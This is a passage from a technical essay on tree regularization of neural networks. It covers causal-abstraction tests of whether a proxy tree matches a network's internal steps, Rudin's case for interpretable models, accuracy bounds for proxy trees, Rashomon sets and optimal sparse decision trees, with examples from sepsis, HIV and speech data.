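If people are going to inspect the network directly, as this reply suggests, the penalty has to produce networks that are easier to understand on the inside, and the tree's faithfulness matters much less. Networks that a small tree can imitate could be easier to understand, since a simple function leaves less to explain. But the penalty doesn't directly constrain the network's internal workings, and a network with 41,400 weights can compute a three-question rule in a very roundabout way. Wu and colleagues ran no experiments to test whether such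 networks are easier to understand on the inside.

Other commenters questioned the definition, arguing that a large decision tree also fails the pen-and-paper test because nobody could remember all its questions, and that even an image classifier trained with the penalty would need a large tree to be accurate. Barnett accepted the point about large trees and said he was not endorsing tree regularization as a safety strategy. He liked the broader idea of training for transparency instead of looking for it afterward.

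*An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, another forum post, shares that hope but asks for mechanistic transparency, which means understanding how the network produces its behaviour. It also calls for inspection methods that rely on trusted algorithms instead of another opaque model. Tree regularization meets this second requirement reasonably well, because CART is simple and well understood, and the APL predictor isn't needed after training. But a proxy tree is a mechanistic description only if its steps match something inside the network.

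### A test for matching steps

Researchers can test this by changing a network's internal values and seeing whether its answers change as the tree predicts. The general theory is called causal abstraction, and its basic experiment is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs called the base and the source. For the three-question tree, it works like this:

1. Run the tree and the network on the source. Record whether the input reaches the tree's third question, and record the value of the hidden unit that is supposed to represent this step.
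2. Run both on the base, but replace the recorded step in the tree and the hidden value in the network with those from the source.
3. Compare the two answers.

If the answers match for every pair of inputs, the hidden unit plays the same causal role as the step in the tree. The share of pairs for which the answers match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Networks P and Q show why this is more informative than fidelity. Suppose all three features are off in the base, and features 0 and 3 are on in the source. The swap sends the base to the tree's third question. Feature 4 is off, so the tree outputs yes. In P, the hidden unit becomes 2 and the network also outputs yes. In Q, the hidden unit becomes 1, but feature 0 is still off in the base, so the network outputs no.

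With three binary features there are 64 possible pairs, few enough to check them all.

| Pairs | Network P | Network Q | Always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 100% | 81% | 88% |
| The 12 in which the swap changes the tree's answer | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Q has the wrong internal step but still matches on 81% of all pairs, because most swaps leave the answer at no. The fidelity scores have the same weakness. Geiger and colleagues avoided it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) by paying particular attention to pairs in which the intervention changes the output. They tested two language models on judging how the meanings of two sentences are related, and compared them with a tree-shaped model of the reasoning. One was an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU, so the method should also work for the networks in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

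A real network may spread a single step across many units. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the formal theory, describes a version of the swap for this case. It translates the hidden values into new coordinates, makes the swap there, and translates the result back. A common way to find these coordinates is to search for a suitable rotation of the hidden values.

In this search, researchers risk finding a match that they created themselves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm, so a perfect score is uninformative. *Parasite Features* (2026) defines a match relative to a chosen family of translations. A claim that a network follows a tree is therefore incomplete unless the researchers also state which translations they allowed.

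The theory also does not specify which interventions to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so two studies of the same network could get different scores. A faithful description isn't necessarily helpful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself. A small proxy tree at least avoids that problem, because it is short enough to read.

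For the sepsis GRU, a researcher could start with the ventilation tree, which first splits patients by consciousness. The tree makes an immediate prediction for patients who are not fully alert and splits the rest by oxygen. The researcher would take the part of the hidden state that seems to represent the result of the first split for a drowsy patient and put it into the network's calculation for an alert patient on little oxygen. Making the same substitution in the tree would change its prediction, so the researcher would check whether the network's prediction changed as well.

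A convincing study would choose a simple family of translations in advance, fit the translation on some pairs of patients, and measure its accuracy on others. It would repeat the procedure with an unpenalized GRU and a proxy tree of the same size, and with a GRU whose weights are random. If the penalized network scored clearly higher than both, the penalty would have changed the network's steps as well as its answers. Wu and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and nobody else appears to have tried it on a tree-regularized network.

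A network can also be trained directly to match a causal model's steps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) makes interchange interventions part of training, so the network learns to respond to each swap as a chosen causal model would. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary imitation, in which a student model learns only to copy its teacher's outputs. Tree regularization could use the latest proxy tree as the causal model. But the tree changes during training, so the network would be learning steps that the next update might remove. It would probably be easier to wait until the tree had settled, then fix it and train the network to match.

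## Why not train a small tree directly?

People who plan to rely on a tree could drop the network and fit the best small tree they can find directly to the true labels. Wu and colleagues answer that standalone trees are less accurate. Their results mostly support this when the trees are compared with the network, but they never measured the accuracy of the proxy tree that people would read.

### Rudin's objection

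*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that one model can't properly explain another. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people can't fully trust either model. They also have to check two models for mistakes instead of one.

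Even when the two models agree, the explanation can mislead. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS may not use race. Similarly, a proxy tree can use a measurement that the network ignores if it is correlated with one that the network uses.

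Rudin writes about explanations that people fit after training. Tree regularization should make a small tree agree with the network more often, but the tree and the network are still two models that disagree on some cases.

Rudin also denies that accuracy usually requires a complicated model. On tabular data with meaningful variables, she writes, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most, while interpreting the results and correcting the data helped significantly. On records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Both examples come from Rudin's own field, and neither involves a network that reads a patient's history hour by hour.

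### How the standalone trees performed

The appendix to the 2017 paper lists one standalone tree for each data set. The table below compares each tree with two penalized GRUs and gives APLs in brackets. The sepsis and HIV APLs are totals over several outcomes, and all the APLs are rough complexity scores.

| Task | Standalone tree | GRU, weaker penalty | GRU, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: ventilation | 0.851 (76.2) | 0.881 (61.0) | 0.834 (48.2) |
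| Sepsis: hospital mortality | 0.702 (76.2) | 0.736 (61.0) | 0.723 (48.2) |
| HIV: mortality | 0.760 (62.2) | 0.818 (54.1) | 0.758 (23.9) |
| HIV: poor adherence | 0.710 (62.2) | 0.725 (54.1) | 0.655 (23.9) |
| Speech | 0.867 (59.2) | 0.900 (28.4) | 0.863 (25.1) |
| Signal-and-noise | 0.921 (29.4) | 0.944 (22.5) | 0.906 (9.1) |

With the weaker penalty, the GRU has a higher AUC than the standalone tree on every task, and its proxy tree is smaller. The stronger penalty makes the proxy trees much smaller still, but the GRU then beats the standalone tree only on hospital mortality.

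The standalone trees in the table are all large, so the table doesn't compare them with the penalized networks at equal APL. For their plots, Wu and colleagues varied the minimum leaf size to get standalone trees of many sizes. They report that none of these trees combined a high AUC with a low APL as well as the penalized networks did.

The comparison favours the network in two ways. A tree gives every case in a leaf the same score, so a tree with 14 leaves can sort patients into at most 14 levels of risk. A network can give every patient a different score, which helps its AUC. The GRU also uses earlier time steps, while the standalone tree uses only the current one. Someone who wanted a good standalone tree would add inputs such as the change in blood oxygen over the last six hours.

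The proxy tree shares both of these handicaps, so much of the network's advantage may be lost on anyone who works from the tree.

### How accurate is the proxy tree?

The published curves plot the network's AUC against the size of its proxy tree, so they can't show whether the proxy tree predicts better than a small tree trained directly. That comparison requires the proxy tree's own accuracy, which can't be determined from its fidelity to the network alone.

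Suppose the network makes a yes-or-no prediction for each of 100 patients and gets 90 right. If the proxy tree agrees with the network on 90 patients, the tree's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 80% if the network is right in all ten disagreements, because the tree is then wrong in those ten cases and also repeats the network's ten mistakes. It is 100% if the ten disagreements are exactly the network's ten mistakes, because the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no answer is the right one.

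In general, if the network's accuracy is $a$ and the fidelity is $f$, the tree's accuracy $t$ satisfies

$$|a+f-1|\;\le\; t\;\le\; 1-|a-f|.$$

If the disagreements were independent of the network's mistakes, the proxy tree in the example would get $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ right. If a standalone tree of the same size got 85% right, the proxy tree would beat it only when the network was right in at most seven of the ten disagreements.

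Wu and colleagues don't report the proxy tree's accuracy in any of their three papers. For the medical tasks, they give the network's AUC rather than its accuracy, so readers can't calculate the bound from the fidelity scores either. In Wang and colleagues' power grid simulations, one proxy tree was about four percentage points less accurate than its network.

On the training data, a proxy tree can't beat the best standalone tree of the same size, which is by definition the tree of that size that makes the fewest errors on the true labels. But CART may not find that tree, and a proxy tree can be more accurate on new data. A network may smooth over mislabelled cases that a standalone tree would fit, and it can label extra inputs for a tree to learn from. This may partly explain why Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees beat ordinary ones on heart disease. So there is a good case for training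 a network, fitting a tree to it and then using only the tree.

The regional experiments give some indirect evidence about whether this would work here. Their baselines included one standalone tree for all inputs and a set of standalone trees, one per region. Under very strong penalties, the network did only about as well as the regional standalone trees, and Wu and colleagues write that fidelity approaches 1 as the penalty grows. If both are true, the proxy trees, the network and the regional standalone trees all perform about equally well under such strong penalties, and training the network gains nothing.

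With a moderate penalty, the network does better than the regional standalone trees. The 2021 paper reports that regional networks "reach much higher AUC at equal APL", but that AUC is again the network's, and the proxy trees might do no better than the standalone trees.

### What the clinicians thought

The sepsis clinician who approved of the ventilation tree but found the mortality tree odd said the trees helped him decide whether to trust the network. Clinicians who worked with Wu and colleagues on the HIV data confirmed that initial viral load and number of previous treatments, two variables near the top of the adherence tree, are useful predictors. Patients with a high initial viral load often need several drugs at once, which makes it harder to take them all as prescribed.

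For the regional penalty, an intensivist reviewed nine trees. He confirmed that consciousness should be a key factor in predicting ventilation, and that the vasopressor trees explained when doctors would use those drugs instead of, say, fluids. He also asked whether the question about oxygen could go higher in the ventilation tree to make its effect easier to see. With a standalone tree, someone could make that change and measure the new tree's accuracy, but rearranging a proxy tree doesn't change the network.

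An HIV specialist could follow the trees' logic. He noticed that the trees predicting mortality included more drugs for patients with weaker immunity, which matched his experience that these patients need more aggressive treatment. Wu and colleagues then showed him two trees for a high-risk group, one from a regularized network and one trained only on that group's records. He preferred the regularized tree because it included more genetic information about the virus, which he could use to reason about drug resistance.

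Most of this feedback doesn't help decide between a proxy tree and a standalone tree. A standalone tree fitted to the same records would probably use many of the same variables, so a doctor might approve of it for the same reasons. Only the HIV specialist compared the two, and he looked at just one pair of trees. The paper doesn't report either tree's accuracy or whether he knew which was which.

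Nobody ran a controlled study. Researchers could show both kinds of tree, at the same size and without labels, to a few dozen clinicians who had no part in the project. They could plant errors in some of the trees and count how many the clinicians find. Plumb and colleagues' house-price experiment shows that a user study can be simple.

### Do simple, accurate models usually exist?

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) approaches this question through the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a family whose training loss is within a small margin of the best model's loss. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to this set.

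A larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. Suppose a family has 100,000 models, of which 1% are accurate and 526 are simple. If the simple models are scattered at random, the chance that none of them is accurate is about $0.99^{526}$, or 0.5%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't scattered at random. Another of their theorems instead assumes that every accurate model has a simple one close to it, and that the loss changes smoothly enough for close models to have similar losses. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently large Rashomon set contains several simple models. However, most of the theory's conditions are hard to check on real data.

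The measured ratios are also tiny. Semenova and colleagues used decision trees with seven levels in tests on 38 data sets, and they count a ratio of $10^{-37}$ percent as large. At that ratio, the random-scatter argument gives a 99% chance that at least one simple model is accurate only if there are about $5\times10^{39}$ of them. A full tree with three levels has seven questions, and with 100 possible splits for each there are only $10^{14}$ ways to choose them, so the argument gives no guarantee for trees that small.

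The experiments are more useful in practice. On the data sets with the largest ratios, five standard algorithms, including logistic regression and CART, came within about five percentage points of each other. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several algorithms before deciding whether to search for a simple model. The search is more likely to succeed if all the algorithms perform similarly.

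The 2017 appendix has enough AUC results for a rough version of this test. The GRUs in this table were trained without a penalty, and the last two columns show the best result for any size of model.

| Task | Logistic regression | Standalone tree | Best HMM | Best GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: hospital mortality | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.729 | 0.760 |
| Sepsis: ventilation | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.824 | 0.893 |
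| HIV: mortality | 0.703 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.851 |
| Speech | 0.775 | 0.867 | 0.925 | 0.962 |

The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.06 to 0.07 for the sepsis outcomes, 0.15 for HIV mortality and 0.19 for speech. A simple model therefore seems most likely to rival the network for sepsis and least likely to do so for speech.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why simple models often do well in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. They show that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios through the way people train models. Predicting mortality may be a noisy problem of this kind, because a patient's survival depends on much that 35 hourly measurements don't capture.

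### Better trees than CART

The standalone trees in all these comparisons come from CART. Rudin asks whether anyone would call it fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Greedy methods, she writes, might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. An optimal sparse tree instead minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training errors}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves}$$

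over all possible trees, where $n$ is the number of training cases. CART's pruning rule has the same form, but pruning can only remove branches from a tree that the greedy search has already built. In this formula, the tree whose size counts is also the tree that makes the predictions.

With $\lambda=0.01$, each extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the training cases. If 10% of cases are positive, a single leaf that always predicts negative scores $0.10+0.01=0.11$, so the best tree can't have more than 11 leaves. Bounds like this let a program rule out huge numbers of trees without examining them. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three rules for predicting rearrest, found a provably optimal rule list for the Florida data in under a minute.

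The search is still hard on larger problems. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) notes that finding deep, sparse trees with existing methods can be computationally infeasible, and offers algorithms that find nearly optimal trees instead. It also cites a 2018 study in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable and, for a given number of leaves, preferred deep trees to shallow ones. However, if eight leaves are equally common, a balanced tree has an APL of 3 and a single long chain has an APL of 4.4, so the penalty would favour the shape that people liked less.

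Several optimal and near-optimal methods also need someone to divide continuous measurements into categories first. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) tests three such methods, with a one-hour limit for each. For sepsis, the choice of categories would matter because the tree can't use a blood pressure threshold that nobody included.

*Talking Trees* (2025) uses an AI agent to build the tree. The agent's trees beat carefully tuned CART trees on 15 of 17 data sets and averaged about 21 leaves, compared with 80 for CART. Some of the improvement came from the agent's preparation of the data, which included creating new variables. When CART used the same prepared data, the agent's trees won on 12 of the 17. They beat trees from SAT, a non-greedy method, on only 13 of 24 measures. Small trees much better than CART's therefore exist for ordinary tabular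 data, but no single method is clearly the best at finding them.

A better search doesn't always produce a tree that predicts better on new data. Rudin mentions a commercial program that used mixed-integer optimization, an exact search technique, but often produced trees no better than CART's. Better search could also help tree regularization. An optimal tree would be too slow to fit after every training step, but fitting one to the finished network might produce a smaller or more faithful proxy.

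A search can also return many good trees instead of one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a way to list the trees in a Rashomon set, which have nearly equal accuracy. An HIV specialist who wanted a standalone tree that used more genetic information could look for one in that list. Comparing the regularized tree with that tree would be fairer than comparing it with a single standalone tree chosen by CART.

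### Choosing which model makes the decision

Anyone who has trained a tree-regularized network can use the network for predictions and the proxy tree as a guide, or use a tree for the predictions. In the power grid example, the network makes about four fewer errors per 100 cases than the proxy tree, but the tree sometimes gives a different answer from the network. If the proxy tree makes the predictions instead, the operator can see the exact reasons for each one.

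A tree also needs fewer inputs, so there are fewer chances for typing errors. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error. By the same calculation, about 30% of patient-hours would contain an error if staff typed in all 35 sepsis measurements by hand. The published ventilation tree needs fewer than two inputs on average.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. For tree regularization, that report should include the accuracy of both a well-optimized standalone tree and the proxy tree on the true labels.

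A standalone tree is the better choice if it is nearly as accurate as the network, particularly when someone has to justify each decision to a patient or a court. It is also much simpler to train and correct. The proxy tree is worth using on its own if it is more accurate on new patients than a standalone tree of the same size. This is most plausible when labels are scarce or noisy and there are plenty of unlabelled cases for the network to label.

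Keeping the network makes sense if it is clearly more accurate than any small tree and staff have time to look into disagreements. HIV mortality could be such a case, since the GRU with the weaker penalty has an AUC 0.058 higher than the standalone tree's. However, nobody has tried an optimized tree with inputs that describe the patient's history. For speech, the unpenalized GRU's AUC is 0.095 higher than the standalone tree's, and the inputs would mean little to most readers of a tree, so using the network without a tree would be reasonable.
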